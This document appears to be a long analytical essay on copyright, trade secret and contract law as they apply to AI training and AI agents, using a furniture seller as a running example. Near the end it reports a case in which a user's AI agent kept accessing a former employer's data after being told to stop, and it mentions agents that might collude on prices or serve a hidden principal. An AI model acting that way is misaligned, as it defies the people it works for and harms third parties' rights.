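In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup called training Claude on books "exceedingly transformative" and compared Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. They complained that it would produce a flood of competing works, and Alsup answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

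Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Under his theory of harm, now known as market dilution, a model trained on romance novels can fill the market with cheap substitutes, so that people buy fewer novels by human authors, even if it never reproduces a page of the originals. He expected such harm to matter more for some kinds of writing than for others, and thought it would often defeat fair use.

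Meta won anyway, because the authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. The evidence also showed that Llama would not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books.

Chhabria seems right that the schoolchildren comparison ignores volume. But his market dilution theory has a difficulty, since a human who floods the market with cheap romances owes nothing to the novelists whose books she learned the genre from. Copyright has usually been concerned with copies and adaptations that compete with the original, and the dilution theory would extend it to competition from non-infringing works. The US Copyright Office supported the theory in its May 2025 report on AI training but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory.

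The judges also split over piracy. Alsup treated acquiring the books and training on them as separate uses. He ruled that the training was fair use, as was scanning books Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training, and ruled that they were fair use too. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network. Alsup's approach is closer to the way the law treats people, who may learn whatever they like from a book but must obtain it lawfully.

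| | *Ross* | *Bartz* (training copies only) | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Legal search engine | Claude language models | Llama language models |
| Purpose and character | Against fair use | For fair use | For fair use |
| Nature of the work | For | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For | For | For |
| Effect on the market | Against | For | For, on the evidence offered |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | Yes | No | No |
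| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

The disagreement over licence fees may matter most. Chhabria thought the authors' argument was circular, because they lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge one. Bibas counted a potential market for training data without raising this objection. The more licences AI companies buy, the less plausible it will seem to deny that this market exists, although some companies buy them only because they fear losing in court.

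### Appeals and settlements

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, upheld the ruling against Ross. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a would-be direct competitor had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). It found Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The appeal covered only originality and fair use, so other questions, such as whether some of the copyrights have expired, still have to go to trial.

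Copyright owners and their critics both think the ruling reaches beyond Ross, which has gone out of business. Madigan (2026) makes the owners' case in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and objects to its handling of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can hardly be put in any other words. The court itself stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Unlike a general-purpose model, Ross had a single product and a single obvious rival. The ruling would be much more dangerous to a developer that trained on news articles to sell a news service.

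A judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz* on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the settlement the largest known in an American copyright case and reports that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small. The money is for the pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review his ruling on training.

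The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal of the ruling for Meta, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports. They argued that the question was novel and that judges had already ruled differently on it, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model is fair use.

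Congress could settle the matter, but politicians disagree. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a bipartisan Senate bill that would make AI companies liable for training on a work without explicit prior consent. In March 2026 the White House said it considered training to be fair use, but recommended leaving the question to the courts and suggested that Congress look at voluntary licensing.

### Europe and Japan

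European Union law permits text and data mining through a specific exception rather than a general fair use defence. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Owners who object must therefore act to prevent copying, which is easier for a large publisher than for an individual author with one book in print.

The mining exception may not protect a model that has memorised works it was trained on. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the exception did not cover them. A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because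 the model did not store the photographs it was trained on. Both are first-instance decisions, and they concern different technologies and statutes, but a developer that sells one model across Europe has to account for both.

Japanese law is more permissive. Since 2019, Japan's copyright act has allowed people to use a work in any way needed for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, provided this doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The act lists information analysis as one such purpose. The exception thus depends explicitly on what the copier wanted from the work, and Lemley and Casey think American courts should apply the same test.

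### Should the freedom to learn cover machines?

Lemley and Casey observe that people often copy an author's words only for the information in them, as a researcher does when she photocopies a journal article. The developer of a self-driving car likewise copies photographs of stop signs so that the car can recognise stop signs, and the photographer's choice of lighting is irrelevant. Copyright isn't supposed to protect the ideas and facts that such copiers want, so Lemley and Casey argue that courts should usually excuse copying for "non-expressive" purposes.

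They also argue that no developer could negotiate with every copyright owner, because a training set may contain millions of works with thousands of owners. A right to refuse would therefore stop the training without getting anyone paid. They expect broad access to data to make AI systems better, safer and fairer.

"Fair Learning" (2021) limits the freedom it defends to train on copyrighted works. It accepts that fair use becomes a much harder question when someone trains a system to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the copier then wants the expression itself. In 2021 the paper could say that a text generator needed to see how people put words together in ordinary conversation. Users now ask models for short stories and speeches and expect them to be well written, so the limit probably applies to more training than it did then.

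The Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning in its 2025 report. It pointed out that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn; a student can't copy every book in the library for her own education, for example. People also retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

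Perfect copying inside the machine does authors little harm unless recognisable material comes out, and developers can do a good deal to prevent that. Speed and scale matter more, because an author of joinery manuals never had to worry that one customer would read his book and then answer every joinery question in the country.

In *Unfair Learning* (2025), David Atkinson objects that every argument for excusing AI companies applies to human beings at least as well. If learning excuses a company that downloads millions of books, it ought to excuse a student who downloads one textbook, and then hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work again. Since nobody is proposing to excuse students, he thinks the companies are asking for a special exemption. Lemley and Casey noticed the same imbalance, remarking that a person who copied as many songs as the music system MuseNet did would be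 in serious trouble, but they argued that the freedom to copy for non-expressive purposes should cover people as well.

A company can reply that the student's download replaces the sale of a textbook to someone who wants to read it, while its model does something else with the text. This answer is fair if the company bought the book but poor if it didn't, because it then skipped the payment that the student must make. Atkinson's argument is therefore strongest against Chhabria's treatment of pirated copies and weaker against Alsup's, which requires a company to obtain its books as a reader would.

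### An agent that reads for one person

The developer trained the model for itself, not at the furniture seller's request, so it can't rely on her freedom to read and has to defend its own copying. But when her agent opens a page on wood movement because she wants to know why her table tops keep cracking, it is acting for her. Privilege through the principal is the natural answer in that case, because she may read the page and is using the agent to do so.

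A web browser copies every page it displays, and courts have avoided treating this as infringement. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the temporary copies on a user's screen and in the browser's cache need no permission from the copyright owner. The Ninth Circuit thought in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) that a browser's automatic cache copies were fair use. In the *Cablevision* case, the court held that data lasting no more than 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too fleeting to count as a copy. An agent usually holds text for longer than that, so an American court would probably need to find fair use to excuse the copying. But if the agent reads a page that its principal may lawfully view, uses it to answer the principal, and then discards it, the case for treating the agent like a browser is strong.

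The case weakens as the agent keeps more. Suppose the seller scans her whole shelf of trade books and uploads the files for the agent to search. She can cite Alsup, who allowed Anthropic to replace the printed books it had bought with digital ones, but Anthropic destroyed the originals and she would presumably keep hers. The other side would cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an oil company's scientist photocopied journal articles for his files. The court found no fair use, partly because publishers offered licences for photocopying. The seller also runs a business, and her searchable archive is rather like the scientist's files. One scanned manual that she bought and doesn't share is probably safe, though less clearly so than most people would assume.

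If the agent instead finds a pirated PDF of a manual the seller doesn't own, her freedom to read doesn't cover the download, because she would infringe if she downloaded it herself. It may be hard to say who made the copy, because she asked a question about oak and the provider's software chose the file. If a court attributed the download to her, her ignorance could reduce the damages but would not excuse her.

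The provider's own copying also needs separate treatment. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in 2024 for copying their articles to supply its AI search service, and the *New York Times* sued it in December 2025. Jurcys and Fenwick report that the *Times* accuses Perplexity of scraping its articles and reproducing them word for word in answers to users, even after repeated demands to stop. Perplexity's users may well be free to read a newspaper through an assistant, but that doesn't give the company a right to stockpile articles in advance and serve them to everyone. The Copyright Office made a similar distinction in 2025, saying that retrieving works to produce summaries or abridged versions is less likely to be transformative than training is.

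A human assistant who reads the trade press and briefs the seller in his own words doesn't infringe copyright, and an agent's short summary for her alone should be treated the same way. But a provider that saves what the agent read and uses it to train the next model is again serving its own purposes. The seller's permission to read can't justify that, no matter what she agreed to in the provider's terms of service.

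### Agents that negotiate licences

In their practical argument, Lemley and Casey assumed that developers cannot license works in bulk. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and the newspaper group News Corp that was reportedly worth over $250 million. Most of the deals they describe involve large publishers or music companies. Individual authors still have little to license that would justify the cost of a lawyer's time.

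Under a proposal called agentic copyright, software agents would negotiate permission to use copyrighted works. An author's agent would hold her terms, such as a price, the credit she wants and the uses she allows, and a user's agent would negotiate with it. The furniture seller's agent, for example, might need one chapter on drying oak and pay a few pence for permission to read it and quote a paragraph. The 1999 Act on electronic contracts already allows such deals, and some of the technology exists. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began to let websites quote a price to automated visitors before showing them a page.

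Jurcys and Fenwick expect such a market to need supervision, because the agents might fail to coordinate, get into conflicts, or collude, for instance by settling on high prices without being told to. They propose supervision on three levels: a baseline of law and institutions, technical protocols, and oversight of the market as a whole. Another danger is that the seller's agent may serve a hidden principal, because the company behind it may have its own deal with a large publisher.

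If all machine reading is free, authors' agents will have nothing to sell, and no licensing market will grow. But requiring a licence for every page would make people pay for their agents to read pages they can open for free in their own browsers, which seems pointless. It would make more sense to charge for pages behind a paywall, for bulk copying, and for copies that a provider keeps.

### What each rule rewards

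Alsup's ruling gives developers a financial reason to buy books rather than pirate them. A used copy might cost a few dollars, and a pirated one has just cost Anthropic about $3,000. But authors get only one ordinary royalty for a new copy and nothing for a used one. They would earn more under a rule that required licences for training, provided that developers bought the licences instead of leaving their books out.

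Leaving copyrighted books out of training data also has drawbacks. Lemley and Casey joke that a model trained only on works old enough to be out of copyright would write with "thous" and "dosts". In 2018 the law professor Amanda Levendowski argued more seriously that fear of copyright claims pushes developers towards data with little legal risk, however biased it is. For the furniture seller, a model that had learned joinery from Victorian manuals might give confident advice about glues that are no longer sold.

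Licensing would also reduce the number of firms able to train models. Few start-ups could match a $250 million content deal, and some owners will refuse to deal with a rival at any price. Thomson Reuters turned Ross down while using the same headnotes to train an AI search function of its own, as Montgomery-Reeves records. Lemley and Casey suggest that in some fields, such as medical technology, the law might compel owners to license databases to competitors on reasonable terms. This deserves more attention, since it would pay the owner without letting it choose who may compete. (Developers that defend their own free use of books often forbid rivals, by contract, to train on their models' output.)

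The worst incentive is for developers to hide what they trained on, because an author can't sue over a book unless she can show that the developer copied it, and the developer holds the records. In September 2026 Meta told a court that it had used just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period to train its AI. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Vagueness about training data is also bad for safety, because outside researchers need to know what a model learned from to judge whether it solved a test or had seen the answers. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Members of the European Parliament have gone further and pushed for a presumption of infringement that a developer could rebut only by being transparent, as Jurcys and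 Fenwick note. That presumption looks promising, because it gives developers a reason to disclose.

The same problem arises on a small scale with agents. If a provider trains its agent only to give good answers, the agent will tend to use the pirated manual whenever that is the best text it can find. The seller won't know unless the agent names its sources, and a provider that fears being sued may prefer to keep no record of them. Holding the provider liable would work better, with some protection if it recorded the agent's sources and showed them to the user. The provider would then have a reason to train its agents to check where a text came from, and the seller could see whether she ought to buy the manual. Making the seller alone liable would change nothing, since she has no control over how the agent searches.

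## Taking skills learned for one employer to the next

Suppose the furniture seller's agent learns a pricing method from handling her sales. It lists each new table at 15 per cent above the target price, waits nine days, then cuts the price on a Sunday evening, when people who saved the listing tend to look again. If her nephew had worked this out as her sales manager, he could probably have left for a rival in the next town and used much of what he had learned. The law allows this by limiting both the contracts that could keep him from joining the rival and what the seller can claim as her secret.

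### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement is a promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving a job. Most of them have been void in California since 1872. The current statute voids any employment non-compete "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The exceptions mainly cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the ban has also applied to contracts signed outside California, and workers can sue employers that try to enforce a void non-compete, according to White & Case's *Global Non-Compete Resource Center*.

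US states that don't ban non-competes generally require them to be reasonable in length and geographic reach (Hrdy and Seaman, *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, 2024). British courts ask whether the clause is wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information or customer contacts. In some sectors they have enforced clauses of up to a year, particularly against founders and senior managers.

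A carelessly drafted clause can fail this kind of test. An employer called AmSpec had a worker promise not to contribute "knowledge" to a competitor, and argued that any reasonable person would read this as knowledge gained at AmSpec. Jenner & Block's *Another Federal Decision Confirms Scrutiny of Noncompete Clauses is Critical* reports that the court disagreed. The clause, read literally, could have prevented the worker from taking a job as a janitor.

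The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, voted 3–2 in April 2024 to ban non-compete agreements nationwide, but a federal court in Texas blocked the ban before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, as the Federal Register records. It still pursues individual employers, including a pet cremation company that had imposed non-competes on more than 1,780 people, some of them hourly labourers. States have passed a wave of laws protecting healthcare workers from non-competes, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*.

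### What a departing worker may use

Even without a non-compete, the seller could sue her nephew for taking trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. But courts in all fifty states refuse to protect an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as trade secrets, as Hrdy (2019) reports in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*. The paradox is that the law encourages employers to share secrets with their staff, but a secret loses its protection if it becomes part of an employee's general skill.

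Hrdy argues that many courts now apply the exclusion too narrowly. They ask only whether people outside the company know the information or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. As a result, the exclusion doesn't cover skills that are secret to one company but that a worker needs to stay in the profession.

In the nephew's case, knowing that a price cut can bring back hesitant buyers is surely general skill. The seller's profit margins and her list of dealers who pay late are much more likely to be secrets. The nine-day rule falls in between, and sensible judges could disagree about it.

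Employers often try to avoid this uncertainty with confidentiality agreements. Hrdy and Seaman cite an estimate that these cover about 57 per cent of American workers. Some have much the same effect as non-competes. One agreement required a securities trader to keep confidential indefinitely any information "usable in" or "relating to" trading securities, which in effect barred him from his occupation for life. Hrdy and Seaman propose that agreements covering more than trade secrets be unenforceable unless the employer proves they are reasonable.

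Courts have struggled for more than a century with information that a worker carries only in his head. In 1911 a New York court said it had no power to make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". Many later courts have held that it makes no difference whether an employee copied a customer list or remembered it. In a 1999 Washington State case, two former employees of an insurance agency had done essentially the same thing, but one had to pay far less because he said he had remembered his top 50 customers, which the appeal judges thought unfair.

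Murphy, in *Can't Get It Out of My Head* (2023), thinks courts have neglected the employee's state of mind. Under the trade secret statutes, someone who uses information learned in confidence is liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that he had a duty to keep it secret. Murphy divides remembered information into five classes. An employee may memorise it deliberately, make an effort to recall it later, or find that it comes to mind unprompted, in each case knowing its source. He may also remember it without remembering its source, or mistake it for his own idea. Murphy would normally hold an employee liable for deliberate memorising, but not for using information whose source he has forgotten. Copyright law is stricter on this point, and a court held George Harrison liable for copying a song subconsciously.

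### The reasons for the freedom, applied to software

The most obvious reason for these rules is that people need to earn a living, and a sales manager who may not use what he knows about sales has little else to offer an employer. An AI agent doesn't need to earn a living. The company behind it may lose revenue if it can't serve a particular customer, but companies routinely accept such limits in contracts.

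Another reason is that workers have little bargaining power and tend to sign what they are given. Legislators have responded by proposing rules that vary by income. A New York bill introduced in 2025 would still allow non-competes for most people paid at least $500,000 a year, and a bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would protect workers paid less than $100,000, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers*.

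With AI agents, the party who hires is usually the weaker one. The furniture seller accepts the provider's standard terms and can't negotiate them. Letting the agent carry her methods elsewhere would therefore protect the stronger party, the provider, against her. California's courts already treat restraints between businesses differently from restraints on workers. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court judged restraints between businesses by whether they were reasonable. If the seller did persuade the provider to promise not to serve other furniture makers in her town, a court might well enforce that promise.

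Worker mobility also helps competition, since people who change jobs spread good methods and start new firms. Hsu, Barankay and Contigiani (2018) studied American states that let employers block an inventor's move if the new job would "inevitably" reveal trade secrets. They compared patents by inventors in those states with patents by inventors elsewhere and found that the stronger employer protection harmed innovation.

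This reason partly applies to AI agents. The seller's rivals would benefit from her pricing method whether a worker or an agent brought it to them, and their customers might too. But an agent can work for a rival without leaving the seller, because the provider can run another copy. A worker takes his knowledge to one new employer at a time, which leaves the old employer some advantage. A model that had absorbed the nine-day rule could make it available to every furniture seller in the country on the day of its release, and the seller would then have less reason to work out another rule. The effect on inventors may also come partly from their hope of a better job, which doesn't apply to software.

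An agent that applies what it learned from one client to work for another could also harm competition in a way that an employee who changes jobs hardly could. If two rivals get their prices from an agent that has learned from both, they may stop undercutting each other without ever speaking. American antitrust agencies warned in 2025 that employers who exchange pay information through an algorithm or third-party software may break the law, and exchanging price information raises the same concern.

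The last reason, which the New York court gave in 1911, is that nobody can make a person forget what they have learned. Whether this applies to an AI agent depends on where the provider stores what the agent has learned.

### Saved memory, weights and continual learning

Most agents remember earlier work through text saved outside the model. The provider stores notes, past conversations or summaries, and its software loads the relevant ones into the model's input when a new task begins. The model doesn't change. If the seller cancels her account, the provider can delete her notes, and the agent then loses access to the nine-day rule.

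The provider does have to find all the copies. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door When Data Is Fed to AI* (2026) points out that agents can leave the same information in logs, intermediate summaries, connected tools and embeddings (lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning). But finding every copy is mostly a matter of good record-keeping.

Fine-tuning is harder to reverse. The provider trains a finished model further on new examples, such as six months of the seller's sales. This slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No single weight contains the nine-day rule, and each changed weight also affects answers about other things, so the provider has no entry to delete.

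The provider can, however, go back to a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. That costs almost nothing if it stored the seller's fine-tuning in a small add-on file, often called an adapter, which it can discard. If it mixed her data with everyone else's in the main model, it may have to retrain the whole model. Bloomberg Government cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

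Researchers are trying to avoid this cost through machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model without starting again. It is not yet reliable enough to satisfy a worried client, because supposedly unlearned material can sometimes be partly recovered. Providers can also add a filter that stops a model from printing a secret, but the secret may still influence its answers. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* describes research which found that fine-tuning a model on one author's writing could bring out text by more than thirty unrelated authors. A small firm's pricing rule would probably be harder to extract than a published author's work, which a model may have seen many times.

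Under continual learning, a model would update its weights while it worked, directly from its dealings with customers. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) describes this as an emerging method that would spare providers from storing large amounts of customer data. It would also make it even harder to remove what the model learned from the seller. Restoring last month's copy would discard everything the model had since learned from every customer, and the provider might have no dataset showing which of it came from the seller.

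The New York court's reason applies somewhat to an agent's weights but hardly at all to its saved notes. But unlike a person, who can't choose whether to have a memory, a provider chooses where its agent stores information. A provider that trains a client's secrets into its main model and then argues that it can't remove them has caused the problem itself. For the same reason, Murphy's leniency towards people who forget where they learned something shouldn't extend to a company that kept no record of its training data.

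Judges and regulators have already acted against products built on someone else's data. The FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had trained on improperly obtained biometric data. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered the insurance software firm Comulate to stop selling any product it had developed, tested or trained using information from its competitor Applied Systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Awards Applied Systems Preliminary Injunction Against Comulate* (2026). Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a judge would order the deletion of a large general-purpose model over one customer's secret, because the remedy would be disproportionate, but they think a forced royalty is still possible.

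### Providers that learn their customers' trade

Dinneen and Vagle worry mainly about a provider that learns how a customer's business works and then competes with it. A law firm's requests to an AI model may reveal its strategies, and a software company's may reveal its code. Each employee discloses a little, but the provider could link hundreds of employees' requests and learn more than any one of them knows. It could then launch a competing product and use the proceeds and new data to improve its models, which would make customers more dependent on it. Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any provider does this now, but they argue that providers have strong reasons to and that the law would do little to stop them.

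A customer's first protection is its contract with the provider. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't use their content to "develop or improve" its services unless they agree, and Anthropic promises not to train models on theirs. Dinneen and Vagle find both promises vague. They may not cover information the provider derives from a customer's requests but never shows the customer, or data about usage patterns. It is also unclear whether they forbid using customer data to build tests, adjust a model's standing instructions, or train a separate classifier. Dinneen and Vagle would have contracts list what the provider may do and forbid everything else, which seems a clear improvement.

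Even a well-drafted promise is hard to enforce, because only the provider knows what data it trained on. The promise may also not last, since providers usually reserve the right to change their terms. Dinneen and Vagle note that Anthropic did not offer Fable 5, its leading model in August 2026, to organisations that insist that none of their data be retained. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work and did not train on it. That is a respectable reason, but it shows that a provider with a good enough model can set conditions.

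Small businesses are often worse off, because they tend to use consumer accounts. The blog Written Description (2025) found no promise of confidentiality in the terms for ordinary ChatGPT users, although users could opt out of training. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (January 2026), a judge dismissed a trade secret claim by a woman who had developed her ideas in ChatGPT, because she had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the terms gave her ownership of the output, but the judge treated secrecy as a separate requirement.

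Trade secret law also requires a plaintiff to identify a particular secret, but a company's data may be valuable to an AI provider because of millions of ordinary details that are only useful together. The law can protect a compilation of known facts if its value comes from being secret. Much of what a provider learns from its customers wouldn't meet that test.

American antitrust law helps even less. The main federal statute addresses firms that exclude their rivals, but a provider that demands data in return for access to its model is exploiting its customers. When the provider enters a customer's market, it adds a competitor, which antitrust law normally encourages unless the provider is dangerously close to a monopoly.

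European law does prohibit exploitation by dominant firms. The European Commission investigated Amazon for using private data about marketplace sellers, much like the furniture seller, to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later wrote the commitment into its Digital Markets Act. But the Commission has left AI services off the list of those the act regulates, and its competition cases can take years.

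Dinneen and Vagle suggest four remedies:

- Let customers tell one another what data protection terms they have negotiated, without risking an antitrust claim.
- Require providers to disclose their training data and submit to outside audits.
- Forbid providers to exploit what they learn from a customer's use without express consent, much as American phone companies may not use what they learn from carrying calls to market other services.
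- Set statutory damages, so that a breach costs more than it earns.

Audits look the most useful of these, because duties and penalties achieve little if nobody can detect a breach. Sharing contract terms would help large companies but would do little for the furniture seller, who doesn't negotiate her terms.

One reply is that much of this is ordinary competition. Supermarkets study what sells and launch their own brands, and shoppers get lower prices. If an AI company can do a law firm's routine work better and more cheaply, the firm's clients gain, and nobody owes the firm protection from that. Dinneen and Vagle take this reply seriously and warn that early regulation could stifle innovation. They also accept that the threat may be smaller than it looks. Much valuable know-how is tacit and never appears in a prompt, and customers can leave if several providers compete or if openly available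 models come close to the best ones.

The reply is convincing when the provider has noticed something that anyone could, such as that furniture sellers will pay for help with pricing. It is much weaker when the provider uses information that a customer gave it for one job. The law lets the nephew use the skills he has acquired to open his own furniture shop, but his duty of loyalty would bar him from competing with his aunt while he managed her sales. A provider that uses what a current customer tells its agent to compete with her is like a nephew who does this.

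### The nine-day rule at a rival's shop

Suppose a rival furniture maker in the next town wants to price his tables better. He could hire the nephew or sign up with the seller's AI provider. If he signs up, the result depends largely on how the provider built its agent.

| | Nephew changes jobs | Agent with separate memory for each client | Model trained on both clients' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the rival | Pricing skill, and whatever he remembers | Nothing learned from the seller, if the separation works | Possibly the nine-day rule itself |
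| Can the seller find out? | Often, by watching the rival and questioning her nephew | Yes, if the provider keeps access logs and shares them | Hardly ever, without the training records |
| Can a court undo it? | It can forbid him to use a secret but can't make him forget it | It can order the provider to delete her notes from the wrong account | It can order retraining or payment, at great expense |

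The agent with separate memories might still work out a nine-day rule from the rival's own sales. The seller would have no complaint, because trade secret law allows independent discovery. The rival would get a capable agent without getting the benefit of the seller's experience.

The seller would have a hard time suing over the trained model. According to Beck Reed Riden, no court has decided who owns a trade secret that an AI system generates, though the business that deploys the system is the most likely owner. Even if the seller owns the method, she has to describe it to sue over it, and she may never have noticed what her agent was doing on Sunday evenings. The rival probably isn't liable either, since he has no reason to know where his agent's advice came from. The remaining possible defendant is the provider, which may argue that its model learned a general skill, just as a sales manager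 would.

A recent case about human employees shows why the argument is awkward. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims by Elon Musk's company xAI that OpenAI had taken its secrets by hiring its staff. One new hire had allegedly taken source code with him, but xAI did not allege that he had used it at OpenAI, and possessing a secret is not in itself misuse. xAI has since amended its complaint. Possession and use are fairly easy to tell apart for a person, who can leave a file unopened, but much harder for a trained model, because the weights trained on the seller's data may contribute to every answer the rival receives.

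Businesses sometimes agree in advance that staff who have seen the other business's information may use whatever remains in their unaided memory. A provider might claim that a model's weights count as memory under such a clause. That would be a bad reading, since businesses accept these clauses because people forget most details.

Separating an agent from a former employer's information also has to work in practice. Benjamin Brown left Capconvert, a search marketing agency, and ran a competing firm with the help of AI agents. A court temporarily barred him from using Capconvert's information or any agent he had developed, trained or prompted with it. Brown said he had told his agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept accessing Capconvert's data in the background. In July 2026 a magistrate judge refused to distinguish his conduct from the agent's and found that he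 had violated the order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026).

The evidence also included what looked like a prompt against opening Capconvert's files. According to the prompt, this was the agent's most important rule, and the agent had broken it in February and "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Another bot apparently disputed that the agent had opened anything, according to the blog post *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026). The ruling against Brown seems fair, because he could have cut off the agent's access to the files instead of asking it not to look. Providers, likewise, protect a client's information better by storing it where another client's agent can't reach it than by instructing that agent not to mention it.

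### Broad learning or loyalty to one client

If providers were free to carry over whatever their agents learned, every file an agent opened would have some value to its provider. Providers would then have a reason to build agents that read more than a task requires and keep what they read. If the furniture seller asked for a delivery quote, the agent might also look through three years of invoices. Clients would respond by withholding information from their agents, which would make the agents worse at their jobs.

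A ban on carrying information from one client to the next would give providers more reason to keep a separate memory for each client, store any fine-tuning in adapters, and test whether deletion has worked. It would also be easier to train an agent to serve the seller's interests if its provider had nothing to gain from her secrets.

But under a strict ban, providers couldn't learn from their agents' mistakes. An agent that misread a timber invoice and ordered the wrong thickness of oak would make the same mistake for later clients. Human professionals are worth hiring largely because of what they learned on earlier clients' work. A ban would also favour providers that had gathered their data before it began, and companies large enough to train an agent on their own records, which a workshop selling forty tables a year can't do. Full deletion would also make it harder to investigate an agent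 that has done something dangerous, as Anthropic's reason for retaining data suggests.

A better approach would keep the distinction that courts already draw for employees and apply it more strictly. A provider could use the invoice mistake to make its agent better at reading invoices, if the seller had agreed to this separately from the general terms and the provider had first removed her prices and customers. It could not carry over the nine-day rule. Some cases will be doubtful, as they are with people, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Hrdy and Seaman would put it on the employer, who wrote the confidentiality agreement and knows what is secret. With AI agents, the provider writes the terms and holds the training records, so it should have to show that its model took only general skill to the rival.

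## Contracts that forbid using an AI to compete with its maker

A provider that learns the furniture seller's trade from her data may be able to compete with her, but its standard terms usually forbid her to use its AI to compete with it. Suppose she has paid an AI company for two years to answer customers' questions about wood care, and has saved 40,000 of the answers. She wants to train a small model on them, stop paying the company, and perhaps sell the model to other furniture makers. The contract makes the answers hers, but it may well forbid her to use them this way.

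### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from using its services to build any competing product, unless Anthropic approves. Customers may not help anyone else do so either. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, are narrower and forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers from using its services to develop competing models, and from trying to extract or replicate Google's own models.

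| | Anthropic (businesses) | OpenAI (individuals) | Google (developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer may not build | Competing products or services, including models | Competing models | Competing models |
| What the customer may not use to build it | The service | The output | The service |
| Who owns the output | The customer, if it complies with the terms | The user | Google claims no ownership |
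| Who answers for what happens | The customer, for all activity under its account | The user, for all activity under the account | The developer, for everything an agentic service does |

None of these clauses defines competing. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may train tools that classify, summarise or search text, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is confusing because training a classifier on Claude's answers normally means using them as targets. The seller's wood-care model writes open-ended text, so Anthropic's rules probably forbid it, even though Anthropic would lose few, if any, customers to it.

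Anthropic's wording also forbids more uses as the company adds products. An accountancy firm that uses Claude to write bookkeeping software does not compete with Anthropic today, but it would if Anthropic launched its own bookkeeping software.

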